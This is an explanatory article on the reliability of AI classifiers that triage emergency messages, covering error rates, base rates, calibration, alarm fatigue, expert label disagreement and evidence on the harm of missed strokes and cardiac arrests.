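# Reliability of language models that classify emergency messages: error costs, calibration and human oversight

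## What emergency message classifiers do and how their errors are counted

An emergency message classifier is a program that estimates whether the sender of a message needs urgent help. Older classifiers searched for keywords or learned from messages that people had labelled by hand. Newer ones often use a large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text and can sort messages by following instructions in ordinary English. The output may be a label such as "emergency", a level on an urgency scale, or a probability.

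The messages come from four main sources, and emergencies can look quite different in each, as these invented examples show. Emergency services receive phone calls, which software can transcribe as the caller speaks, and in many places they also receive text messages. A caller might say, "He was talking a minute ago and now he's making a snoring noise and I can't wake him." The caller doesn't mention cardiac arrest, but snoring gasps in an unconscious person are a common sign of it. Clinics receive patient messages through websites and apps: "My calf has been swollen since the flight and now it hurts to breathe in. Any appointments next week?" The request is routine, but the symptoms fit a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs. In crisis line chats, people may express danger indirectly, as in "I gave my dog to the neighbour today, she'll be good to him." In floods, fires and earthquakes,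 people post publicly for help: "Water at second stair, 14 Elm St, grandma can't climb." That post may come from someone in the house or from a cousin in another city, or it may be a copy of one that rescuers answered hours ago.

### From message to action

In the call about the snoring man, speech recognition software first turns the audio into text, and translation software follows if the caller speaks another language. Every later step depends on the transcript. If the software transcribes "can't wake him" as "can wake him", the classifier receives a description of a man who is only asleep. The transcript also leaves out the caller's tone and the sound of the man's breathing. *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), an overview from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists transcription, translation, keyword alerts and call triage among the uses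 of AI in emergency call centres, and describes AI there as decision support for staff.

The model then receives the transcript with a written instruction, which might define the urgency levels and ask for one of them. Suppose it returns a 30% probability that the message is an emergency. That number is useful only to the extent that the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of all the messages given this probability really are emergencies. There are methods for testing and correcting calibration. The system raises an alarm when the probability is above a set threshold, so 30% sets off an alarm if the threshold is 10% but not if it is 50%.

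A person may then check the message. Passing a message to a person instead of accepting the model's label is called deferral, and the choice of which messages to pass matters a great deal. Staff who review only the alarms can remove false ones, but they will not find an emergency that set off no alarm. Waukesha County (2026), in Wisconsin, reports a wider check, in which a dispatcher reviews every non-emergency call processed by an AI assistant called Aurelian. Even a full review can fail because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. A reviewer who sees "not urgent" above the message about the swollen calf may read the message as a scheduling request.

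The last step is the action: sending an ambulance, phoning the patient, joining the chat, or leaving the message where it is.

### Who acts on the output

The same model can be fairly harmless or quite dangerous depending on its use. One use is ranking a queue. Government Technology quotes a description of the ordinary queue for 911, the US emergency number, as "blind", since call-takers cannot put the most serious call first. A classifier that reorders the queue leaves every message in it, so a wrong label causes delay, which can be fatal.

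A classifier can also give a second opinion while a person handles the message. At Westcomm, a regional dispatch centre in western Massachusetts, software transcribes each 911 call and flags key details while the dispatcher talks, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls*. If the software misses a detail, the dispatcher may still hear it.

In screening, the software deals with the caller first and hands over to a person whatever falls outside its limits. An emergency then reaches a person only if the software recognises it or the caller insists. Some systems also complete calls without involving a person. In Monterey County, California, 2,920 of 9,635 calls (about 30%) in April 2024 ended without a call-taker, according to *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by NTIA, the US agency that advises the White House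 on telecommunications. The software's decision on those calls was final unless the caller rang back or someone reviewed the record.

### Counting errors in 10,000 messages

Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages a day and 200 of them are real emergencies. The base rate, the share of all incoming messages that are real emergencies, is then 2%. Suppose also that the classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real emergencies that the classifier flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-emergencies that it flags. One day's results look like this:

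| | Real emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 190 | 980 | 1,170 |
| No alarm | 10 | 8,820 | 8,830 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The 10 are missed emergencies, meaning real emergencies that the classifier labels as less urgent. Statisticians call these false negatives, and medical writers call them under-triage. The 980 are false alarms, also known as false positives or over-triage. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real emergencies, here 190 out of 1,170, or about 16%.

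That may seem surprisingly bad for a classifier that catches 95% of emergencies. The reason is that the 10% false-alarm rate applies to 9,800 messages, while the 95% sensitivity applies to only 200. Writing $s$ for sensitivity, $f$ for the false-alarm rate and $b$ for the base rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Another way to see it is through odds. Before the classifier runs, the odds that a given message is an emergency are 1 to 49. An alarm multiplies those odds by $s/f$, which is 9.5, and gives 9.5 to 49. So the alarm carries a lot of information, but it starts from a very low point. The same classifier would perform quite differently on lines with other base rates, even if its sensitivity and false-alarm rate stayed exactly the same:

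| Base rate | Emergencies caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 19 | 1 | 998 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 190 | 10 | 980 | 16% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 100 | 800 | 70% |

Precision measured on a busy emergency line is therefore a poor guide to precision in a clinic's inbox. The same is true of precision measured on a test set in which half the messages are emergencies, which would be about 90% for this classifier. At a base rate of 2%, with sensitivity still at 95%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to just under 2% for precision to reach even 50%.

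Overall accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier gets right, is misleading here because it gives every message the same weight and nearly all of the messages are harmless. The classifier in the example is right about 9,010 of 10,000 messages, or 90.1%. A program that never raised an alarm would be right 98% of the time but would miss all 200 emergencies. A vendor could also truthfully say that 99.9% of the messages without an alarm were not emergencies, even though the classifier misses one emergency in twenty.

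Lowering the threshold reduces missed emergencies but increases false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 98% and the false-alarm rate to 20%. The service would then miss 4 emergencies a day instead of 10, but handle 1,960 false alarms instead of 980. That is about 163 extra false alarms for each extra emergency caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a missed emergency is considered than a false alarm. The service should use the lower threshold if the ratio is 200, but keep the original if it is 50. A general formula gives the best threshold for any cost ratio, provided the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

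These counts assume that somebody knows which 200 messages were real emergencies. In practice, the classifier is scored against reference labels, which experts usually set, and where the experts are wrong, the table is wrong too. A service can fill in the table before anyone relies on the tool by running a silent trial. It runs the classifier on all 10,000 live messages each day without showing staff the output, then later compares that output with the reference labels.

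### How far such tools are in use

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of US 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure comes from State of AI in Public Safety, a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. It covers all kinds of AI and combines centres that were only evaluating a product with those that used one every day. Respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers.

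The share of centres that let software sort calls is probably much smaller than 42%. A 2025 survey of 1,379 public safety professionals found that only 4% of centres used automated screening tools, according to EMS1. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reported that among centres that had adopted AI, 25% used it for transcription, 19% used it for translation, and 10% were piloting triage or virtual assistants. Carbyne, a company that sells such software, helped run that survey. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between 4% and 42% does not measure a year's growth.

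Individual deployments can still be large. An AI call-taker named AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months at Lake County 911 in Indiana, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported that Seattle's fire department has used AI on live medical calls since 2023. NTIA's *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025) credits AI tools with cutting non-emergency call volume by up to 40% at Jeffcom 911 in Colorado and by an average of 36% in Monterey County. It also lists the lack of national standards as an obstacle to adoption.

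Reducing the volume of calls helps when centres are short of staff, but it does not measure error, because the queue shrinks whether the software closes a call rightly or wrongly. In the example above, closing every message that did not trigger an alarm would shrink the queue by 88% and miss ten emergencies a day.

New Orleans runs one of the narrowest systems. A single car crash can prompt many 911 calls, which delay other callers. The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the city's 911 service, has used a Carbyne tool to handle these duplicates since the fall of 2023. According to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the tool takes a call only if every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of an already reported crash. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language,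 returns the caller to the queue for a human. A caller who says "yes" hears that responders know about the crash, and that anyone who was involved or has more information should stay on the line. Others may hang up. OPCD says it doesn't use the tool for any other type of 911 call.

The tool sorts calls by the caller's location and the caller's own answer, without judging urgency, and sends calls to a person by default. A caller may still say "yes" and hang up when the call was needed, for instance if there has been a second crash around the corner and the caller mistakes it for the first. OPCD says that its compliance team has audited the tool heavily, but its explainer gives no error counts. The agency's director, Karl Fasold, estimated that call-takers get back at least two hours a day, Government Technology reported. Fasold is more relaxed about the city's 311 line for non-emergency requests,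 where OPCD is working on an AI tool to answer calls. "If it messes up, it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience," he told Axios in *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). This treats errors on 311 as less serious than errors on 911, where someone could die, but it assumes that people with emergencies do not ring 311.

Westcomm's planned system in Massachusetts has a harder task. The centre serves five municipalities and a county sheriff's department. By July 1, 2026, it had taken about 79,500 calls that year on its non-emergency line and almost 30,300 on 911. The software, made by Prepared, is meant to answer the non-emergency line and handle matters such as gun permits, noise complaints and power outages. People will still answer 911 calls. According to the April minutes of Westcomm's operations committee, the system will transfer a call to a person if it involves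 a medical problem, a fire or a threat, if the caller is frustrated or asks for a human, or after repeated misunderstandings (Westcomm, 2026). Firehouse reported that dispatchers will even take calls about an older person who has slid gently to the floor and only needs help getting up. As of August 2026 the system had not gone live, and officials hoped to start it within two months.

Under these rules, the software does not determine how urgent a medical call is, but it must still classify whether a call is medical or has turned into a fight, and that classification has its own sensitivity. Westcomm's deputy director, Anthony Massoia, tested this by calling with a made-up noise complaint that escalated into violence, and the software brought in a dispatcher. Westcomm (2026) described a subsequent live trial in its May minutes. It lasted about an hour and a half and covered 18 calls, roughly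 half of them from police officers and firefighters, who had full conversations without realising that they were talking to a machine. The trial exposed routing problems, and Westcomm is now working on a way to send its own responders straight to a dispatcher. But a trial of that size can show almost nothing about missed emergencies. If 2% of calls to the line were emergencies, there would be about a 70% chance that 18 calls contained none.

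## How missed emergencies and false alarms cause harm

A missed emergency causes harm when the wrong label delays help or changes the kind of help that arrives. The best measurements of this harm come from calls that human dispatchers sorted, because health services can link those calls to ambulance and hospital records. Much the same events would follow if software set the priority, so these measurements are a reasonable guide to the harm a model's mistakes would cause in the same service.

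### A missed stroke

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Doctors can dissolve the clot with a drug, a treatment called thrombolysis, but usually only within four and a half hours of the first symptoms. In *Associations between emergency call stroke triage and pre-hospital delay*, Gude, Valentin and colleagues (2023) followed 3,546 Danish patients with this kind of stroke who had reached the emergency line within three hours of their first symptoms. Dispatchers recognised 74.6% of the strokes and missed the other 901.

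When Danish dispatchers missed a stroke, they often sent a lower-priority ambulance. A level A ambulance leaves within minutes, while a level B ambulance may leave up to half an hour later. Dispatchers sent level B to 30.4% of the missed strokes and only 0.8% of the recognised ones. Most of the missed patients still got level A because the dispatcher had noticed another alarming symptom.

Patients whose strokes were missed reached specialist care about 33 minutes later on average than those whose strokes were recognised, but their ambulances arrived only about 3 minutes later. Much more of the delay came from going to the wrong hospital. Fourteen Danish hospitals had an emergency department but didn't admit acute stroke patients, and a crew that doesn't suspect a stroke drives to the nearest emergency department. About 25% of patients with missed strokes went first to a hospital without stroke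 treatment, compared with 14% of those with recognised strokes. Patients with missed strokes who later needed a transfer spent nearly five hours on average at the first hospital.

Among patients whose strokes dispatchers missed, 37.7% received thrombolysis, compared with 46.7% of those whose strokes were recognised. Some of that gap may not be due to the dispatcher's label, because the missed strokes may have had unusual symptoms that would also mislead crews and doctors. However, the two groups were similar in age and general health.

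*Effect of treatment delay, age, and stroke severity* (Emberson, Lees and colleagues, 2014) pooled nine randomised trials with 6,756 patients to measure how such delays affect recovery from stroke. Among patients treated within 3 hours, 32.9% of those who received the clot-dissolving drug recovered without significant disability, compared with 23.1% of those who did not. Between 3 and 4.5 hours, the figures were 35.3% and 30.1%. After 4.5 hours, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The drug can also cause fatal bleeding in the brain, and this risk did not fall as the benefit shrank.

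Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of the harm from missed strokes. For every 100 missed strokes, about 9 fewer patients get the drug, and between one in twenty and one in ten of those 9 would have avoided disability because of it. That is between half a good recovery and one good recovery lost. Missed patients who still get treatment arrive about 13 minutes later. *Ambulance service call handler and clinician identification of stroke* cites estimates that each minute saved adds 1.8 to 4.2 days of healthy life, so each of these patients would lose about 23 to 53 days.

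### A missed cardiac arrest

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood and the person's chance of survival falls within minutes. *Recognising out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls increases bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Viereck, Møller and colleagues, 2017) covers 779 calls about cardiac arrests in the Copenhagen region in which nobody had started CPR before the call. Dispatchers recognised 70.1% of the arrests.

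For cardiac arrest, ambulance priority mattered even less than it did for stroke, since 90.8% of patients whose arrests were missed still got a top-priority ambulance. The main difference was in whether patients received CPR before it arrived. Dispatchers who recognised an arrest nearly always told the caller how to give CPR, and 69.3% of patients whose arrests were recognised received it from a bystander, compared with 28.1% of those whose arrests were missed.

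Among patients whose collapse was witnessed, 25.2% were alive after 30 days if the dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest, compared with 11.4% if the dispatcher missed it. Across all arrests, the figures were 13.4% and 10.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The smaller difference would make sense if many people who collapsed alone were already beyond help when found. But dispatchers recognised only 61.4% of witnessed arrests, compared with 80.5% of unwitnessed ones. A person who has just collapsed may still gasp or have a seizure, and *Swedish dispatchers’ compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* lists both as signs that make an arrest harder to recognise. The overall sensitivity of 70% does not show that dispatchers missed arrests more often among the patients who had the most to gain from recognition.

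*Time to bystander CPR and survival for witnessed out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Abdel Jawad, Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of delay in bystander CPR in 194,807 witnessed arrests from an American registry. The table shows the odds of surviving to leave hospital relative to those for patients who got no bystander CPR, where 1 means no difference.

| Bystander CPR began after | Odds of survival relative to no bystander CPR |
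|---|---|
| 0–1 minutes | 1.78 |
| 2–3 minutes | 1.57 |
| 4–5 minutes | 1.23 |
| 6–7 minutes | 1.25 |
| 8–9 minutes | 1.13 |
| 10 minutes or more | 0.80 |

The last figure probably doesn't mean that late CPR is harmful. Those patients had gone at least ten minutes without it, while the comparison group includes people whom an ambulance crew may have reached sooner. Longer delays were also associated with lower survival in a separate analysis of 78,048 patients who all received bystander CPR, *Association Between Delays in Time to Bystander CPR and Survival* (2023). The odds of survival were 9% lower when CPR began after 2 to 3 minutes, and 27% lower after 4 to 5, than when it began within a minute.

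### Who else might catch the error

A wrong label does less harm if somebody else soon sees the patient. In *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch*, Andersen, Johnsen and colleagues (2014) traced 94,488 Danish callers who had not been given top priority. Of these, 152 died the same day and had records complete enough to review. Three outside specialists judged that a different response might have prevented 18 of the deaths, or about one for every 5,200 callers, but that none was definitely preventable.

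In 13 of the 18 cases, the call-taker did not use the dispatch protocol or used it wrongly. One man found his 77-year-old mother on the floor and told the call-taker that she might have a broken arm. He also mentioned twice that she was having severe trouble breathing. The call-taker recorded a possible fracture and sent a level B ambulance, and the mother was in cardiac arrest when it arrived.

This low death rate is not a reliable estimate for a classifier in a clinic's inbox. All but one of the 152 patients were in categories that get an ambulance, most with a target of 15 to 20 minutes, so a crew soon checked the call-taker's judgement in person. A clinic message labelled "routine" may go unread until Monday. The audit also left out later deaths and lasting disability.

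The other safeguards work only in some cases. A second call helps if the patient gets worse and somebody is there to notice, but a person who lives alone may be unable to make one. A bystander who knows CPR can start without being told, as bystanders did in some of the missed cardiac arrests in Copenhagen. Nurses can also support dispatchers, but in *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*, which covered 25,025 Swedish calls, their support did not make priorities more accurate overall, and dispatchers working alone under-triaged less often. However, nurses joined only 1,302 of those calls, which may have been the harder ones.

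Vague messages need particular care. According to *The difficult medical emergency call*, death rates were about 26% higher among second-priority callers with an "unclear problem" than among those with a specific complaint, after adjustment for differences between the groups. There was no such gap at top priority. The gap at second priority may exist because some of the vague callers were sicker than their priority implied.

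### Occupied crews and ignored alerts

A false alarm takes up time that someone else may need. For the recognised Danish strokes, the average time from the call to arrival at hospital was about 53 minutes. If each of the 980 daily false alarms in the earlier example of 10,000 messages occupied an ambulance for that long, they would keep about 36 crews busy around the clock. Any patients those crews brought in would also need assessment, which would lengthen the wait for everyone else in the emergency department. In a clinic, a false alarm might require only a phone call from a nurse.

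Frequent false alarms can also cause alarm fatigue, in which staff start to answer alerts slowly, check them carelessly or ignore them. This fatigue can cancel out the benefit of a more sensitive classifier. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold raised the number of emergencies flagged each day from 190 to 196 but also doubled the false alarms. If the extra false alarms made staff just over 3% less likely to act on a real alert, they would act on no more emergencies than before, because 97% of 196 is about 190.

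### How false alarms delay real emergencies

Even perfectly attentive staff can only read so fast. Suppose one reviewer handles an average of 60 alerts an hour in the order they arrive. Alerts arrive at random times, and some take longer to handle than others. If $\lambda$ is the number of alerts arriving per hour and $\mu$ is the number the reviewer can handle per hour, the standard formula for this kind of queue gives the mean wait before the reviewer opens an alert, in hours:

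$$W = \frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu-\lambda)}$$

| Alerts per hour | Mean wait |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 minute |
| 40 | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 5 minutes |
| 57 | 19 minutes |
| 59 | 59 minutes |

Going from 50 to 57 alerts an hour adds 14% to the reviewer's work but nearly quadruples the wait. The reviewer can keep up on average, but alerts come in bunches, and the reviewer can't use idle time during a lull to work on alerts that haven't arrived yet. At 57 an hour, the reviewer has time to clear only three waiting alerts each hour.

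The classifier in the earlier example raises 1,170 alerts a day, or about 49 an hour, which one reviewer could just about manage. If the service lowered the threshold slightly and got 7 more false alarms an hour, or 168 a day, it would catch roughly one more emergency a day, because each extra emergency caught in that example came with about 163 extra false alarms. But the mean wait for the other 190 flagged emergencies would rise from about 4 minutes to about 13. In cardiac arrest, bystander CPR showed no benefit when it began after 10 minutes or more. Moving all the way to the lower threshold in the example would produce about 90 alerts an hour, and the backlog would grow by 30 every hour.

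A second reviewer working from the same queue would cut the 19-minute wait to about 17 seconds. The harm from one more false alarm therefore depends heavily on how busy the reviewers already are, which matters when a service decides how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one missed emergency. Reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first would also help, though an emergency with a low score would then wait longer.

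### When an alarm brings the police

In some settings, a false alarm harms the person who wrote the message. Thousands of American school districts use software that scans what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm or violence. For an Associated Press investigation, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) examined records from Lawrence, Kansas, which uses a product called Gaggle. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. One student said she was flagged for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

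A precision of just over a third is better than the 16% in the earlier example, and officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Whether that precision is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat with friends who had been teasing her about her tan. Gaggle was monitoring the chat, and police arrested her that morning. Her family says she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

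Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, replied that the school had not used the product as intended, which is to find early warning signs before the police need to be involved. He wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". Patterson has a fair point about who chose the punishment, but a 2023 Tennessee law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left them little room to use the product as he describes. A company that sells software under such a law can expect some of its false alarms to lead to arrests.

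Alerts can also lead to forced medical care. Lurye reported that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations over four years. Some of the children hospitalised may have been in real danger, but the total does not show how many. An attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center said that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic.

Human review before an alert goes out might prevent some of this, but many companies do not advertise it. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 school monitoring companies. Ten said they used AI to flag pupils' activity, and six said they had a human review team. Two offered a crisis response in which company staff could contact the police at their own discretion.

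Review also has to stop the response in time. A lawsuit alleges that it failed to do so with a different kind of system, made by Omnilert, which looks for guns in school camera footage. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reported that police in Baltimore County, Maryland, allegedly detained four teenagers at gunpoint in October 2025 after the system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, even though the alert had already been cancelled.

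### How often human triage goes wrong

People who triage patients often make both kinds of error, and some services have decided how much of each they will accept. The American College of Surgeons has recommended 5–10% under-triage and 30–50% over-triage for injured patients in the field, according to *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre*. These targets allow many false alarms to limit missed emergencies. Medical dispatch has no agreed targets. The dispatch centre in that study had 78% over-triage and 4.6% under-triage.

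The second number, 4.6%, is the share of lower-priority calls that turned out to be emergencies, and it stays low because most such calls are harmless. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review, lists the same centre with a sensitivity of 86%, which means its dispatchers missed 14% of emergencies. Anyone comparing a model with human staff has to check which of these two rates a source means by "under-triage".

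Results vary widely by condition. *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls* (Viereck, Møller and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 16 studies covering 6,955 patients. The table compares its results with those for stroke and for high-priority calls in general.

| What dispatchers had to recognise | Sensitivity | Precision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest, median of 16 studies | 73.9% (range 14.1–96.9%) | 67.4% (7 studies) | Viereck and colleagues |
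| Stroke, range in an earlier review | 41–83% | 42–68% | *Ambulance service call handler and clinician identification of stroke* |
| Any high-priority case, one centre | 86% | 21.7% | *The accuracy of medical dispatch* |

Some of the variation arises because the studies differed in which patients they included and what counted as recognising an arrest. Overall triage rates are just as hard to compare. *Overtriage and undertriage in a prehospital system over 7 years* (Carenzo, Barra and colleagues, 2013) reported median over-triage of only 10.0% and under-triage of 1.5% across 122,384 ambulance responses in Novara, Italy. It seems unlikely that Novara's dispatchers were that much better than dispatchers elsewhere.

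Software could improve considerably on these human results. In an English study of 184 cardiac arrests, *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, the calls for about 80% of the patients included the word "unconscious" and a description of absent, ineffective or noisy breathing, but call handlers correctly dispatched 72.8% of the arrests. A model with 80% sensitivity for cardiac arrest would improve on the 71% recognition rate that the Swedish study cites for Copenhagen, but it would do worse than the 83% cited for Stockholm and the 96% cited for Oslo.

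### The same mistake at every site

Suppose a model and a group of dispatchers both miss 26% of cardiac arrests. The model could still do more harm, because its misses are more likely to fall on the same kinds of call every time. A caller who gets nowhere with one dispatcher can ring back and reach another. If the two dispatchers' errors were independent, both would miss the arrest only about 7% of the time. If the caller gives the same description to the same model, it will probably make the same mistake. In general, if $m$ is the chance of a miss and $r$ is the correlation between the first and second miss:

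$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$$

With $m = 0.26$, the result is 7% when $r$ is 0, 16% when $r$ is 0.5, and 26% when $r$ is 1. Human errors are correlated too, since a gasping patient can mislead almost anyone. But two people with different training and experience will usually differ more than two runs of one model.

The problem grows when many services buy the same product. Suppose 100 centres like the one in the earlier example each receive 200 emergencies a day, and their shared model always misses emergencies from people who describe their symptoms in one particular way. If those people account for 1% of emergencies, the model misses 200 a day across all the centres. Each centre has only two such cases a day among 10,000 messages, so its staff could easily mistake them for bad luck.

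One advantage of a shared model is that its maker can correct a mistake everywhere at once, but someone has to notice the mistake first. Comparing services is one way to do that. Oslo's 96% is evidence that Copenhagen's dispatchers could recognise more arrests than they do. If both cities used the same model and it missed the same kinds of calls in each, comparing their results would not reveal the mistake.

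## Defining an emergency: expert labels and written rules

Hospital records showed which of the Danish callers had had strokes. Most messages are never checked against such records, so services ask clinicians to read them and decide which were emergencies. These decisions become the reference labels, and a classifier's measured sensitivity is the share of clinician-labelled emergencies that it also flags. But clinicians often disagree with each other about which messages are emergencies.

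Noora Health, a non-profit, trains families in Indian hospitals to care for mothers and newborns. After families go home, they can ask questions over WhatsApp, where nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports that two Noora clinicians independently labelled 769 real queries from this service as emergencies or non-emergencies and agreed on 83% of them.

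### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who labelled messages at random would still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa is a score that removes this agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "emergency". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Noora's clinicians had a kappa of 0.626, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. Their actual agreement was about 28 percentage points higher, out of a possible 45.

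The correction makes a bigger difference when emergencies are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, suppose two clinicians each label 200 messages as emergencies, but only 100 of those are the same. They agree on 98% of the messages because nearly all are harmless and both label them that way, but their kappa is only 0.49.

Noora's result is fairly ordinary. *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds* compared 21 telephone triage nurses with reference experts on 15 scenarios. The mean kappa was 0.61, but three nurses scored 0.20 or less, even after an adjustment for how cautious each nurse was. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, which tested a triage scale for use before patients reach hospital, raters between them assigned all four urgency levels to each of nine of the 30 cases.

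Some of this disagreement comes from missing information. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the judgements of 186 physicians who had graded AI answers to health questions against written criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest was specific to each case.

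### What disagreement does to a measured miss rate

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, worked out how faulty reference labels distort a test's measured sensitivity. Let $b$ be the base rate, $s$ and $f$ the classifier's true sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and $s_e$ and $f_e$ the same two rates for the experts. If the classifier and the experts make their mistakes independently:

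$$\text{measured sensitivity} = \frac{b\,s\,s_e + (1-b)\,f\,f_e}{b\,s_e + (1-b)\,f_e}$$

Measured sensitivity is the share of expert-labelled emergencies that the classifier also flags. The classifier in the earlier example has a true sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Suppose the experts recognise all 200 real emergencies but also label 98 of the 9,800 harmless messages (1%) as emergencies. The classifier flags 190 of the real emergencies and about 10 of the 98 mislabelled messages, so it seems to catch 200 out of 298. Its measured miss rate is therefore 33%, although its true miss rate is 5%.

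Mistakes that the experts and the classifier share have the opposite effect. If the 10 emergencies that the classifier misses are so vaguely worded that the experts miss them too, the experts label only the other 190 as emergencies. The classifier flags all of those, so its measured sensitivity is 100%. A low kappa therefore means that the measured miss rate may be wrong, but it does not show in which direction.

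### Settling on a label

Where Noora's clinicians disagreed, the study used the senior clinician's label. This is quick and gives every query one answer, but it makes the reference label for each disputed query one person's opinion. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that an adjudicator's label should count as just another expert's opinion, since a different adjudicator might have chosen differently. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) cites a study in which an AI system's measured accuracy depended heavily on who sat on the expert panel.

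Noora's second clinician would have had a sensitivity of about 80% and a precision of about 71% if scored like a classifier against the senior clinician's labels. These are rough estimates based on the published agreement figures.

Another method is to collect more opinions and require a consensus. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) obtained five to eight ratings for each of 112 invented psychiatric cases, from clinicians whose agreement (kappa) was 0.502. In 62 cases, at least 75% of the ratings gave the same level, which became the only correct answer. In another 48, all or all but one of the ratings fell on two neighbouring levels, and either level counted as correct. The consensus analysis excluded the remaining two cases.

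Dropping every disputed case would make a test easier than real work, but combining disputed and clear cases in one score can hide a model's weakness. Elangovan and colleagues found an example in chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority label about 95% of the time when at least four of the five agreed, and 63% of the time when they split three to two. In spotting medical devices such as tubes, the radiologists beat two leading AI models by more than 20 points on the clear images, using a score that combines precision and sensitivity. On the disputed images, the models scored slightly higher than the radiologists. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, and evaluations of emergency classifiers would benefit from doing the same.

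Experts can also accept a range of answers from the start. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases. Three physicians used published clinical guidelines to give each case one urgency level, or two neighbouring levels if both were reasonable. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.90. The guidelines probably helped them agree, but all three belonged to the study team, and allowing two levels left less room for disagreement.

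Accepting more than one answer as correct can make a tool look much safer. According to the study's supplementary tables, 99.5% of answers were correct for cases where either "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" or "go to the emergency department" was accepted, compared with 48.4% for cases where only the emergency department was accepted. The second group covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, so its cases may also have been harder. But the scoring differed too, since advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours counted as correct for a suspected blood clot in the leg and as a missed emergency for the asthma attack.

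When a message lacks a crucial fact, it is better to label it as needing that fact. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) includes "information needed" among its four labels. This is the correct label for 286 of its 1,059 test messages, such as "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) uses a "conditionally emergent" label for messages whose urgency depends on something the sender hasn't mentioned. Noora's labels have no such middle option.

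### From a list of danger signs to written rules

Noora's first classifier prompted a language model with a list of danger signs and a request for a label with reasons. The clinicians instead followed an unwritten decision tree that they had learned through training and experience. In that tree, a fever is an emergency in a newborn but usually isn't in an older child.

The clinical team then turned it into 231 rules. Of these, 141 apply whenever a symptom, such as a seizure, is present. The other 90 also require a second symptom or a particular context. After a birth, for example, leg swelling counts as an emergency only if the patient also has chest pain or trouble breathing. Such a rule would catch the invented clinic message about a swollen calf, because the sender also says it hurts to breathe in.

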